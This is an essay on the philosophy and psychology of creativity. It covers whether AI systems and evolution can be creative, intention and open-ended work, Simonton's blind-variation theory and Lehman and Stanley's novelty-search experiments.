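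The *Guernica* sentence is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone knows Picasso painted *Guernica*. "*Guernica* is enormous, but no one is responsible for it" also sounds wrong, and being enormous has nothing to do with responsibility. The Pollock example shows that people care about the process, but not that they care only about what the artist intended. Pollock said he painted in a kind of trance, and he left handprints and cigarette butts on his canvases without noticing. Paul and Stokes list this among the things Maggie might mention, and it seems to help her case.

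Each step of the argument from praise is also open to doubt. First, calling something creative is not always praise. Nobody who accuses a company of "creative accounting" means it as a compliment, and Livingston called his sadist creative without admiring him. Second, people praise a wine without supposing that it is responsible for its taste, which differs from giving someone credit. Rimmer observes that nobody deserves credit for being double-jointed, and he thinks it equally senseless to praise a computer for making something new and valuable. The argument works only if calling something creative always gives credit and is never just praise of the kind people give a wine. Third, responsibility may require an agent, but it does not always require that the agent intended the result. A driver who pulls out without looking is responsible for the crash, although he did not intend it.

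In *Creativity Without Agency*, Currie and Turner (2023) propose giving up the link between creativity and praise. Their opponents argue that evolution cannot be creative because only intentional processes are. Currie and Turner see no reason to accept this restriction apart from intuitions about praise and blame, so they ask how much anyone would lose by dropping it. Evolution would still have produced original and surprising things, such as the horns and frills of *Triceratops* and its relatives.

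They construct a version of flair that does not require an agent. A process has this flair if it works in the ways Boden describes, is sensitive to context, is spontaneous and prompts inquiry. In people, goals and understanding give rise to these features, so people deserve praise for them. Georges de Mestral, who spent years developing Velcro after finding burrs on his dog's fur, therefore still deserves credit. Evolution can have the same features without deserving praise for them.

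Calling both evolution and de Mestral creative causes few problems for someone studying how new forms arise, but someone deciding whom to admire would need another word for what only de Mestral has.

The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan agrees that creativity is connected with praise but denies that the connection is part of what "creative" means. He says people are naturally inclined to praise artists for their work, and that it makes no sense to praise a fluke. He thinks this explains why it seems wrong to call the paint-spiller creative, but it does not imply that every creative thing must come from someone who deserves praise. Training has tuned an AI system to produce its pictures, so they are not flukes, and on his view they can be creative even if nobody earns any credit.

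Pearson and colleagues think this reply dismisses praise too quickly, because calling an AI system creative also sounds like a compliment. They suggest that people use the word to express approval of an ability to produce new and valuable things. Approval of a person usually takes the form of praise, but an AI system can receive approval without deserving anything. They admit that harmful creativity is an exception. But if there can be exceptions, approval seems only to accompany the word usually, which is what Langland-Hassan said about praise.

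### Brainard on responsibility and curiosity

In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, the philosopher Lindsay Brainard argues that AI systems fail the agency requirement even though their outputs are not accidents. She points out that her houseplants grow towards the window neither by accident nor intentionally. Showing that a picture was not an accident therefore does not show that it was intended.

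One of Brainard's supporting reasons is now out of date, because she wrote in the summer of 2023 about systems such as GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. She cited Microsoft researchers who had found that GPT-4 had no "inner dialogue" for working through steps and did not review its answers unless a user prompted it. Later reasoning models write out intermediate steps, and often check and revise them, before they answer. But her main argument is about responsibility, so improvements in reasoning do not address it.

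Brainard considers two accounts of responsibility for an achievement. On Gary Watson's account, an action is attributable to someone if it comes from her own values and shows what she stands for. A scientist who devises a new hypothesis shows her commitment to understanding nature, and others can judge her as a scientist by that hypothesis, even if they would not blame her for a poor one. Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese and got a funny one praising cheddar and brie, but she denies that it revealed a sense of humour or a fondness for cheese in ChatGPT.

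On Susan Wolf's more demanding account, a creator is responsible in the deeper sense only if they can perceive and appreciate the world as we do. Wolf imagines learning that an eye condition made El Greco insensitive to the elongated style of his portraits. He would still have painted them intentionally, but Wolf thinks it would be a mistake to judge him by qualities he could not see in them. ChatGPT cannot taste cheese, so by this standard it deserves no credit for the sonnet.

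Both standards risk excluding too many people. A copywriter who dislikes cheese can write a brilliant jingle for a dairy, and it will not reveal a love of cheese in her either. Brainard could reply that the jingle reveals something else she values, perhaps wit or doing a job well, and that ChatGPT values nothing. That may be right, but then the argument depends on what it takes to have a value or an end of one's own.

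Brainard then adds a condition of her own, that creativity requires curiosity, which she defines as "a motivation to pursue epistemic goods". These goods include truth, knowledge and understanding, and she argues that creative work always yields one. She compares a carpenter who builds a dollhouse exactly as a library book instructs with another who starts from a vague idea and discovers what works as she goes. Only the second carpenter has explored anything, and only she is creative. If creativity is also something a person does, rather than something that just happens to her, it is natural to think that she must be pursuing the discovery. Brainard's *What is Creativity?* develops a general account of creativity as successful exploration. She concludes that current AI models are not creative, even though they create things, because they have neither agency nor curiosity.

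A lack of curiosity would explain why the studio visitor was not creative, since he was not trying to find anything out. It might also explain another of Brainard's examples, in which someone wakes with a stiff arm and stretches it in different ways until it feels better, making movements she has never made before and copying nobody. Brainard uses this example against Kronfeldner, who holds that originality and spontaneity are enough for creativity. It is also a problem for Livingston, because the stretch is a new and effective means to an end and so appears to meet Livingston's minimal condition. Brainard is surely right that the stretch does not belong with the achievements people prize, although Livingston could say that it is creative to a very small degree.

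It is hard to decide how strong the curiosity has to be. Suppose the copywriter has no interest in cheese or jingles and only wants to go home at five. She still wants to find out which words will work, because she cannot leave until she has them. If that is curiosity, nearly anyone who tries to solve a new problem is curious, and requiring curiosity adds little to requiring agency. But if curiosity has to be an interest in knowing something for its own sake, she lacks it, and her jingle would not count as creative, which seems wrong.

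The same choice affects machines. Engineers give some reinforcement learning systems extra reward for reaching situations that the systems predict badly, and they call this reward curiosity. Such a system seeks out what it has not yet learned to predict, but there seems to be little reason to say that it wants knowledge for its own sake.

### Whom people call creative

Many of these arguments rely on claims about how people use the word "creative", which evidence can support or undermine. Pearson and colleagues searched two large collections of English text for the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". They used Google's collection of books and News on the Web, which contains 23.5 billion words from online newspapers and magazines since 2010, and they report results up to 2022 for both. Both collections show a recent rise in "creative AI",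 and in the books the rise is steep from about 2017.

Pearson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and they acknowledge that some of the writers may have been denying that AI is creative. "Creative AI" can also mean software for creative work, as when Brainard calls a painter's brush a creative tool. And the phrase would become more common if people wrote more about AI of every kind, even if nobody had changed their mind about its creativity. Comparing it with a phrase such as "medical AI" would have helped to rule this out.

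The date of the rise is also uncertain. The book search settings average each year with the three years on either side, so an increase that began in 2020 could lift the curve as early as 2017. Both sets of results end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. They show that the phrase had become familiar, but provide little evidence of whether people considered AI creative, then or now.

In 2022 the philosopher Caterina Moruzzi published a factorial survey, which varies several features of the cases that participants judge. Pearson and colleagues report that participants rated artificial systems significantly lower than humans for both agency and creativity, and that the two ratings tended to rise and fall together. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, participants who explained their ratings were reluctant to give up control to machines in creative work and overwhelmingly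 called the systems "tools".

The correlation between ratings of agency and creativity is roughly what Paul and Stokes would expect, but it does not show that people judge creativity by first deciding whether something is an agent. They might do it the other way round, or a general dislike of machines might lower both ratings. Pearson and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey in which most people in the United States did not believe that AI is conscious. Any of these people who call AI creative are probably not assuming that it has conscious intentions, but the survey result alone does not show that many of them do call it creative.

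An experiment could test the accident argument more directly by showing everyone the same picture with different stories about its origin. One group would read that a visitor spilled the paints, and another that a painter tripped and happened to produce the picture she had planned. A third would read that the picture was a cloth a painter had wiped her brushes on for years, and a fourth that a painter had planned the picture and painted it in the usual way. Participants would rate the picture and the person separately. If people deny that the spill is creative because it was unintended, they should give the painter who wiped her brushes a low rating for creativity and the painter who tripped a higher one. If they deny it because the result was luck, the order should be reversed.

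## Creative work whose end is not known in advance

Suppose a painter plans a picture down to the last brushstroke and then paints it. She intended the result, but it was no longer new to her when she started painting. If the picture did surprise her, it is hard to see how she could have intended it. Anyone who thinks creativity requires both intention and personal novelty has to explain how the same work can involve both.

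In *The Programming Theory of Creativity*, Allen (2025) divides this puzzle into two problems. The logical problem is how someone can intentionally produce something new to them. The creditworthiness problem is why they deserve credit for features they did not foresee. Solving the first does not solve the second, since a painter might intend to paint something and get the best part of it by luck.

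The planned picture does seem to have been new to the painter earlier, when she thought of it, but the same puzzle then arises about the idea. Brainard gives the example of a child who makes up a joke: "Why did the baseball player go to jail? He stole second base." The joke is old but new to the child. She cannot have intended to think of that joke, because she would have needed to have it in mind already. The same is true of every new idea, so if creativity requires intending the specific new thing, nobody has ever been creative. The child could, however, intend something less specific, such as making up a joke about baseball.

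### Craft, art and the unknown target

In *The Principles of Art*, Collingwood (1938) separates craft from art by whether the maker must know the result in advance. A carpenter decides on a table and its measurements before making it, but an artist need not have a plan. Collingwood imagines a sculptor who is only playing with some clay when it turns into a little dancing man under his fingers, and Collingwood sees no reason to deny that this is art. He also thinks that an artist finds out exactly what an emotion is by expressing it.

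Collingwood held that to create is to make something deliberately and responsibly without knowing in advance what will come of it, so he did not regard art as accidental. He denied that art needs a preconceived end, but he accepted that a planned work can be art, since the same object can be both art and craft.

In 1958 the philosopher Vincent Tomas drew a similar contrast between a rifleman and an artist, which Glickman (1976) sets out and then criticises in *Creativity in the Arts*. The rifleman knows what he wants to hit and how to hit it, and if he misses, he has broken one of the rules of good shooting. The artist doesn't know at the start what her target is, but she has a sense of direction because she can tell that some directions are wrong. Tomas called this "critical control". When she goes wrong she feels something like a kick, and she tries another way, hoping not to be kicked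 again.

Glickman objects that none of this separates creative artists from uncreative ones. A bad painter can start without a clear idea, feel the kicks, correct the picture and still produce something dull. Another may go wrong and feel no kick. Good work that comes in a single outpouring poses the opposite problem. Tomas thought Nietzsche would still have exercised control over *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* if he later reread it calmly and judged it adequate. Glickman finds it paradoxical that the book's creativity should depend on whether Nietzsche looked it over, when every word is the same either way.

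He proposes that "create" works like "win". A runner does not do the winning in addition to the running, and nobody creates in addition to painting or writing. A painter has created something if the painting turns out new and valuable. This explains why "How do you know you're creating?" is a sensible question and "How do you know you're painting?" is a silly one.

But Glickman also counts curing a patient as an achievement, and a doctor has cured a patient only if the doctor treated the patient and the patient got well. If creating is like curing, it requires more than a new and valuable product, and Tomas could still be right about what else it requires. Glickman can reply that some achievements need no preceding effort. Yet he denies that a monkey that happens to type a Shakespeare sonnet is as creative a poet as Shakespeare unless the monkey can be a poet at all, and nobody could learn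 whether it can from the sonnet.

### What keeps the work on course

If Tomas is right that artists cannot yet see what they are steering towards, something else must guide them. Beardsley (1965), in *On the Creation of Art*, compared two theories of what guides them. On a propulsive theory, something present from the beginning, such as an emotion, drives the work and keeps it on course. On a finalistic theory, the end guides the artist, much as what would count as a solution guides someone solving a problem.

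Beardsley rejected both theories. He took Collingwood's view to be propulsive, and asked how an artist who learned what he felt only by expressing it could check that the finished poem expressed that same feeling. The finalistic theory has the difficulty Tomas pointed out, that the target may not exist at the start. A novelist who sets out to write about a marriage can find after three chapters that she is writing about the couple's daughter.

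Beardsley himself holds that the unfinished work guides the artist at each stage. The work begins with what he calls an "incept", perhaps a line of verse or a scrap of melody, which may pop into the artist's mind or come from outside. A poet who has written one line considers whether she wants to mean what it says. She writes a second line because of the first, and the two make some third lines possible and others absurd.

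Beardsley's argument leaves room for many small goals that arise during the work. A poet who crosses out a word because it spoils the rhythm of a line, for example, wants a better rhythm. The argument counts against the idea that a single goal, set at the start, explains every later step.

Beardsley also thought that a work's aesthetic value did not depend on how it came about, and would be the same if it were made by "a volcano or by a falling slop-bucket". Stokes, in *A Metaphysics of Creativity*, grants that this is somewhat plausible for aesthetic value. But he disagrees with Beardsley that creativity is also located in the finished work, arguing that a theory of art should fit the way people actually criticise and appreciate art, and that they care how artists work.

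### Refining a vague idea

The philosopher Antonia Peacocke has a more recent solution to the puzzle, the refinement model, which Allen describes and criticises. Early on, the artist has what Peacocke calls a "proto-work", an idea so indefinite that the artist can refer to it only as "this" or "that". A songwriter might have a mood and three notes, and think, "I want to do justice to that." She tries a fourth note, compares the result with the idea, and finds it too cheerful, so she tries another. Step by step, she brings the song closer to the idea and makes the vague idea definite.

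This answers both of Allen's problems. The songwriter intended the song, since she was trying throughout to express that idea well. The song was new to her because she never had the whole of it in mind, and if she had, there would have been nothing left to compose. She deserves credit because she chose each change for how well it seemed to suit the idea.

Allen accepts that some creative work starts with a proto-work but objects that other work starts without one. He quotes the painter Duaiv, who says that he sometimes doesn't know what he is going to do, and Francis Bacon, who called himself "a medium for accident and chance". He notes that Peacocke can cite Picasso, who said that a painting never really changes from start to finish. None of these remarks is strong evidence. Beardsley found artists' descriptions of their own methods often whimsical and misleading, and a painter who has just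 finished a picture may well overstate or understate how clearly he foresaw it. Interviews with many artists should be somewhat better evidence. Townsend interviewed thirty professional artists and divides their work into the genesis of an idea, its development and its separation from the artist at an exhibition. That order fits Peacocke's view, but an artist could start with an idea and still abandon it during development.

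Improvisation is a better counterexample. A pianist who sits down with no tune in mind has nothing to do justice to when she plays the first bar. Peacocke could reply that a proto-work appears after a few bars, once there is a theme to develop, and this is probably true of much improvising. But that reply doesn't explain the first bar, or the playing of a pianist who keeps dropping one theme for another.

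Allen's alternative has two layers of intention. A planning intention sets a direction, as when a food scientist decides to look for a new material to grow cultured meat on. Implementation intentions are for specific actions, such as ordering petri dishes or pouring a certain solution into a test tube. The plan makes some of these intentions much more likely than others, but it does not determine which ones the scientist will form. In another example, a novelist plans a story about climate change and space colonies. He comes across articles that propose depopulation as a remedy, and thinks of a twist in which the colonists' ship has no destination. He hadn't planned this twist, but he probably wouldn't have thought of it if he hadn't set out to write that story.

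This correctly excludes the case of an artist who trips and spills paint. Allen requires the plan to work through specific intentions, and the artist never formed an intention to trip. Probability alone would not exclude the spill, because someone who intends to paint all day is much more likely than other people to spill paint on a canvas.

The theory deals less well with luck. The gardener who drew walnut shells from her slips of paper had a plan to protect her lettuces, and that plan led to her intention to spread the shells, so she passes Allen's test as easily as Livingston's. Surrealist automatism, in which an artist lets the pencil wander over the page, raises a similar difficulty. The intention to draw this way makes it likely that the pencil will move, but it hardly makes any one line more likely than another. Allen has explained how the drawing can be both intended and new, but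 not really why the artist deserves credit for this drawing in particular. The explanation may lie in a practised hand or in an eye for which drawings to keep, neither of which is an intention.

### Exploration as an end

Brainard developed her account of creativity as successful exploration for cases like these. Exploration in her narrow sense is deliberate, since nobody explores a place without meaning to look around, and it aims to discover something new to the explorer. It also has no predetermined plan, which excludes guided tours and the carpenter who follows the library book. Someone who changes a recipe a little is exploring slightly, and so is slightly creative.

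She connects this with Gaut's view that a creative act must be partly unforeseen. Under his "ignorance principle", a creative person cannot know both the end and the means precisely beforehand, but can know one of them. Fosbury, for example, knew his end and had to find the means, while Collingwood's sculptor knew neither what he was making nor how he would make it.

The exploration succeeds if the explorer learns something. In 1933 Nikola Tesla described a camera that would photograph thoughts, on the theory that a thought produces an image on the retina. Hills and Bird cite it as a creative idea with no value. Brainard answers that Tesla learned how mind reading would be possible if his other beliefs were true, and that this understanding had value even though those beliefs were false. The same answer helps with Saccheri, a difficult case for Livingston. Saccheri's failed proofs of the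 parallel postulate taught him a great deal about what follows if the postulate is false.

It is quite hard to fail by this standard. Brainard's example of a failure is a comedian who writes down a funny line and then realises that she heard it in someone else's act. But even she has learned something, since she now knows that she still has no new joke. To count her as failing, Brainard has to require that the discovery be about the thing explored, in this case what would be funny.

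Brainard calls exploration "aim-governed", which suggests a way to defend the teleological account. Someone who explores has the end of finding out what is there, even if she can't say what she will find. If that is a real end, open-ended work isn't a counterexample to the claim that creativity serves an end. Livingston's minimal condition might then apply directly to such work, with "finding out" as the kind of action.

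Livingston's account applies less well to such work than it first seems to. Suppose a potter mixes a glaze by feel every week and fires it to see what she gets. One week it comes out a deep blue flecked with gold, unlike anything she has seen. Her end was to find out what the glaze would do, and she achieved it by the method she had used for years. The new glaze is the result of her search, not a means she used in it. Livingston could count that week's exact mixture as a new means, but then every week's mixture would be one too, and the previous week's dull brown glaze would be just as creative, because it also told her what she wanted to know.

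A weaker teleological account handles the potter better. It requires that the new thing result from pursuing an end and that the maker be able to judge it by that end, but the new thing need not be a means to the end. For the potter to judge her results this way, her end must be more than finding out what happens. She also wants a good glaze, so she can judge the blue better than the brown. This account keeps Livingston's claim that someone must be pursuing an end, but not his claim that creative novelty lies in the means.

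It must still exclude Gaut's visitor, even if he came to the studio to look around. He would then have been exploring and would have learned what spilled paint looks like on canvas. But he did not trip in order to see anything, so the spill was not part of his exploration.

### Chance and purpose in the discovery of penicillin

Scientific discoveries often mix accident with purpose. Allen quotes a writer who reports that, in a survey of European patent holders, half of the patents came from a process that could be called serendipitous. Many of those inventors had their idea while pursuing a different goal in an unrelated project.

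The history of penicillin has three parts that people often treat as one, and the first is a chance event. In 1928 Fleming was studying staphylococci, a common group of bacteria, at St Mary's Hospital in London. He left some culture plates on a bench when he went on holiday, and a mould spore landed on one of them. This contamination served no purpose of his, and bacteriologists normally try to avoid it.

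The second is the noticing. Fleming examined the plates in September to learn about staphylococci, not to find a mould that killed them. His earlier discovery of lysozyme, a substance in tears and mucus that destroys some bacteria, probably helped, because it gave him reason to find the clear patch around the mould interesting. He now had a new question, what the mould was producing, and he grew more of the mould to answer it. This is exploration in Brainard's sense, and it began only after the accident.

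The third part is the use of penicillin. In his 1929 paper, Fleming suggested that it might serve as an antiseptic, but he gave special attention to using it in the laboratory to isolate a bacterium that doctors then associated with influenza. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford later purified enough penicillin to test as a treatment. In May 1940 they infected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci and gave penicillin to four. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the other four were alive. The end was definite and known in advance, and the means was new, so Livingston's condition fits the treatment very well, though it does not fit the spore at all.

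Serendipity can also start in the mind. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by the fire, when he pictured a snake seizing its own tail. He told the story in 1890, twenty-five years after publishing the structure, so the details may not be reliable. Allen considers saying that this was too much like an accident to be creative, but prefers to say that Kekulé had been working on the problem for some time and that his mind kept working on it unconsciously. If so, Kekulé was pursuing the structure of benzene all along, though he did not intend to picture a snake.

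### A particular result and a general end

In most of these cases the maker had a general goal but did not intend the particular result. The child meant to make up a joke, but not that specific one, and Kekulé was trying to find the structure of benzene before he had any idea that it was a ring. The puzzle arises only if intending to make something requires having all of it in mind beforehand. People rarely intend things that way, even when they are not being creative. For example, someone who goes out to buy a newspaper does not intend to buy the particular copy at the top of the pile.

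An end can be too general to guide what someone does. Allen discusses people who want simply "to make something creative", and he suspects that this is only a "quasi-intention" until they settle on something narrower, because it gives them no reason to pick up a brush rather than a saw. Even search algorithms that reward only novelty need some measure of what counts as different. A reasonable test of whether an end is specific enough is whether some results would count as failures. A cook who has no particular sauce in mind can still make one that is too salty, and Tomas's artist can still go in a wrong direction. A painter who would be equally content with any result has hardly any end to guide the work.

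The visitor who knocks the paints over a second time, hoping for another beautiful picture, passes this test, because a brown puddle would disappoint him. Like the cook, he wants a good result but has no particular one in mind. But the cook can taste the sauce and add lemon, while the visitor can only wait until the paint stops running and decide whether to keep the canvas.

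## Blind variation, evolution and search without an objective

The visitor who spills paint on purpose makes something first and judges it afterwards. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought in general works like this, by blind variation and selective retention. By variations he mainly meant "thought trials", ideas that a person tries out in her head and mostly drops before telling anyone.

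Variation can be blind without being random. A thief who tries every combination of a bicycle lock from 000 to 999 follows a strict order, but his trials are blind because he has no more reason to expect success from 417 than from 416. Campbell gave examples of blindness but no precise definition, according to Simonton's history of the theory, *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022). Campbell later tried calling the variations "unjustified", but the word never caught on.

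### Simonton's three numbers

Psychologists and philosophers argued about Campbell's theory for decades. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested that they could not agree because neither side had defined "creativity" or "blindness". He describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1:

- p is the probability that the idea occurs to the person at the start.
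- u is how useful the idea finally turns out to be.
- v is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand.

The closer v is to 0, the blinder the idea. In the 2022 version, an idea's creativity for the person who has it is c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), and its "sightedness" is s = p × u × v. A mathematician who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula thinks of the formula at once and knows it will work. Here p, u and v are all 1, so sightedness is 1 and creativity is 0.

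The gardener who drew walnut shells at random has p = 0.05, u = 1 and v = 0, which gives her a high score of c = 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95. An unusual idea that came from an informed hunch, with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5, scores about 0.41. When the gardener spreads the shells again next spring, knowing that they work, her score falls to 0.

Simonton accepts that luck can score this highly, and says only an extremely valuable serendipitous discovery can reach the maximum of 1. Gaut holds nearly the opposite view, that pure luck earns no credit. But the formula seems to measure how much a person gains from an idea she could not have counted on, rather than how much credit she deserves for it.

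Simonton's definitions also make every highly creative idea blind, because his definition of creativity includes low prior knowledge. He presents the theory as a direct corollary of that definition, which makes it hard to refute but also means that the formula provides no evidence about how people think. He had earlier drawn a more testable prediction from the theory, that the proportion of a person's works that succeed does not depend on how many works she produces. Several later studies challenged that prediction.

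### Whether creative guesses are blind

Critics such as the psychologist Robert Sternberg object that creative people, unlike the bicycle thief, use what they know to guide their guesses. Simonton replies that critics often don't define guidance. They may mean that experts never consider ideas they know to be useless. No modern chemist, for example, would explain a reaction by phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. Simonton grants that this happens all the time but considers it trivial, because the excluded ideas would not have been creative anyway.

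It seems less trivial if we count the ideas that remain. Suppose the gardener has a thousand things in her house and shed, and only the walnut shells will keep slugs away. If she picks at random from all of them, her chance of success is one in a thousand. If she knows enough about slugs to rule out 980, it is one in twenty. She still can't tell which of those twenty will work, but her knowledge has made success fifty times more likely. A theory based only on how blind the winning guess was leaves out most of what she contributed.

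*The Principle of Blind Variation* offers another reply, which follows Campbell's later work. People do have expectations about what will work, but they got them from earlier trial and error, so all knowledge goes back to blind variation. This may be true, but it doesn't make the later guesses blind, so the critics can keep their objection. A locksmith who learned her trade by fumbling with hundreds of locks still knows what she is doing when she opens the next one. Campbell's theory is more plausible if blindness comes in degrees and creative people are usually somewhere in the middle.

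### How a thing arises and why it stays

Someone who doubts that all creative thought is blind can still use Campbell's distinction between how a thing arises and why it is kept. Suppose a poet means to type "word", types "world" by mistake, and sees that the line is better this way. The new word arose by accident, but she keeps it because it serves her goal of writing a good line.

This helps the teleological account explain lucky discoveries, because something new can arise by accident and become a means to an end later. The poet typed "world" when her finger slipped, but she was using it once she decided to leave it in.

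Creative work can consist mostly of choosing. Currie and Turner describe a songwriter who notes down hundreds of haphazard lyrics and works only a few of them into a song. But choosing something for a purpose is not enough to make someone its creator. A woman who buys a painting because it will suit her hall has chosen it for a purpose, and nobody would say that she created it. The poet is perhaps different because each accident she keeps affects what she tries next. Once "world" is in the line, she may rewrite the next line to match, and that line makes further changes possible.

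Natural selection also builds on the variations it retains, although no one chooses them. Campbell did not base his theory on Darwin or cite him. The idea that thought proceeds by variation and selection is older than the *Origin of Species*, since the philosopher Alexander Bain published a version of it in 1855. Darwin bought Bain's book on a friend's recommendation but, according to Simonton, never read it.

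### Whether evolution is creative

Currie and Turner argue that evolution is itself creative, and they find a biological counterpart for each of Boden's three processes. Sexual reproduction combines the genes of two parents, sometimes from different species, as when a horse and a donkey produce a mule. Mutation, inheritance and selection together explore the forms open to a population. Evolution can also transform what is possible. Once organisms had many cells, they could grow much larger, and their cells could specialise. Such transformations are rare, but Currie and Turner point out that human ones on the scale of agriculture or the printing press are rare too.

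They argue that mutation may be random but selection is not, because the environment affects which variants survive. This is their answer to the objection that random mutation makes evolution no more creative than the spilled paint. For the studio to resemble evolution, the visitor would have to spill paint over a thousand canvases, keep the best few, copy them with small changes, and repeat this for many generations. Selection would have shaped the final pictures, so they would not be flukes even if every change was accidental.

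Currie and Turner call this responsiveness to the environment "sensitivity". Pearson and colleagues take them to mean that evolution adapts to obstacles, or "adaptive hurdles", much as an agent changes its approach when something blocks its goal. This reading goes further than Currie and Turner do. They don't describe evolution as overcoming obstacles on the way to anything, and they accept that it has no specific goal.

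The difference matters because adjusting to obstacles is part of being goal-directed. The cat that tries the window when nobody is behind the door still wants the same breakfast. When fish colonise a dark cave, their descendants may lose their eyes over many generations. The population has responded to the darkness, but the darkness was not an obstacle to an outcome that stayed fixed throughout. Reproduction would be a strange target, because although selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, it can favour a trait that spreads now and later contributes to the species' extinction. Evolution is sensitive to circumstances, but it is at best doubtful whether it is goal-directed.

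Those who think creativity requires purpose can therefore reply that evolution is creative only by analogy. Livingston, for example, reserves the word "creative" for purposeful behaviour and its products. On this view, a biologist who speaks of evolution's creativity is using a metaphor, like someone who says that a river has carved a valley.

Currie and Turner would accept two concepts of creativity, one with goals and understanding and one without, though they prefer a single concept because it explains what the two kinds have in common. They call the choice partly "a matter of taste". If so, not much of the dispute is about evolution. Both sides agree that evolution has no purpose and that it produces original and well-adapted forms by a cumulative process. They disagree about whether that is enough to call it creative, and Livingston could accept two concepts without giving up any of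 his account of creative action.

Currie and Turner's other proposal is more radical and starts from the product. On this view, a process is creative if its results are worth engaging with aesthetically and if learning how they came about enriches that engagement. By this standard, they say, even the random process behind Gaut's accidental painting was creative, although nobody deserves praise for it. This weakens their answer about spilled paint, because sensitivity no longer separates evolution from the spill. They suggest that one might bring sensitivity back by counting only the kind of appreciation that leads people to ask about such processes, but they leave the details open.

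### How novelty search works

Pearson and colleagues contrast evolution with AI systems, which they say start with goals, in the sense of program end points. Some programs are closer to evolution than this contrast suggests. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested novelty search, a method that does not use the goal its designers care about.

Novelty search is a kind of evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions, makes slightly altered copies of the best, and repeats the cycle. Normally the score measures progress towards an objective, so the search can get stuck when reaching the objective requires first moving away from it. Lehman and Stanley compare this with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they first have to push their fingers further in, which a score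 based on the distance between their fingers would never reward.

Novelty search rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. In one experiment, the candidates were small neural networks that each steered a simulated robot through a maze.

1. The program records each robot's behaviour as a few numbers. In the maze, these were the coordinates of the place where the robot was when its time ran out.
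2. It compares the robot with the rest of the current population and with an archive of past robots. The novelty score is the average distance to the k most similar ones, ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where μ₁ is the nearest neighbour of x, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and used the square of the straight-line distance.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the robot goes into the archive. This makes it harder for the search to return to old behaviour and count it as new.
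4. The robots with the highest scores are the most likely to become parents of the next ones.

An example with k = 2 shows how novelty search differs from rewarding progress. The archive contains three robots, which stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the exit is at (2, 2). Robot A stops at (1, 1). Its squared distances from the three are 2, 1 and 1, so its novelty score, the average of the two smallest, is 1. Robot B stops at (5, 1). Its squared distances are 26, 17 and 25, so its score is 21. Novelty search therefore scores B much higher than A, whereas a search by objective would rank A higher because it is about 1.4 units from the exit and B is about 3.2 away.

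With an archive threshold of 6, B goes into the archive and A does not. Suppose A has dropped out of the population by the time another robot stops at (5, 2). The new robot is very close to B, so its two smallest squared distances are 1 and 20, and it scores 10.5, half of what a robot earned for stopping in that corner of the maze before.

### The maze and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with two other versions of the same evolutionary algorithm, which scored robots differently. Search by objective gave higher scores to robots that stopped closer to the exit, measured in a straight line. The other version gave every robot a random score, to check that novelty search was not just random search. The medium maze had some dead ends near the exit. In the hard maze, robots had to move well away from the exit before they could reach it.

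| Task | Novelty search | Search by objective | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |
| Walking robot, average distance over 50 runs | 4.04 metres | 2.88 metres | not tested |

Both methods always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials, 18,274 on average against 56,334. The hard maze produced the striking result. Rewarding robots for getting closer to the exit worked no better than giving them random scores, while rewarding them for ending up somewhere new worked almost every time. (A later passage in the paper gives the objective search four successes instead of three, which hardly changes the comparison.)

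In the other experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had fifteen seconds to walk as far as it could. The program recorded the robot's position every second, and in novelty search, falling over in a new way could score as well as walking. No distance counted as success, so Lehman and Stanley reported how far the robots got. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from objective-based search covered 6.8 metres.

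A robot that throws itself forward covers more ground than one that takes a wobbly step and collapses, so search by objective tends to keep the lunge, although the wobbly step is closer to walking. This helps explain why search by objective settled on movements of fewer than four steps in more than 40 per cent of its runs. Four in five runs of novelty search found a repeating gait.

### What guided the search

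When robots were scored at random, they solved the hard maze in only four runs, so variation without useful selection was not enough. This is evidence that the robots in novelty search did not reach the exit by accident. Novelty search selects strongly for being different, and Lehman and Stanley insist that it is not a random walk. The robots' success also does not show that goals are bad for discovery, because Lehman and Stanley replaced the objective of reaching the exit with another score for the program to maximise.

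The designers also decided what counted as different. They recorded where a robot stopped and ignored its route, because the task was to get somewhere. If they had recorded only how often a robot turned left, reaching the exit for the first time might not have counted as new. Their choice therefore gave the search some information about the task, though not the location of the exit.

Novelty search worked with several measures of a robot's behaviour, though not equally well. When Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 points along each robot's route instead of only the last, it did about as well. It also worked when they divided the maze into a grid of sixteen squares and treated all robots in the same square as identical, although it took about three times as long. But when they described each robot by its distance from the exit alone, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots on opposite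 sides of the exit can be equally far from it, so the search could mistake a useful new position for a dead end it had already found.

Removing two outer walls hurt performance even more, because robots could now score well for novelty by driving into the empty space outside in slightly different directions, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in five runs out of a hundred and search by objective in two, which is not a statistically significant difference. Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like a wall limits the possible behaviours. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" in general.

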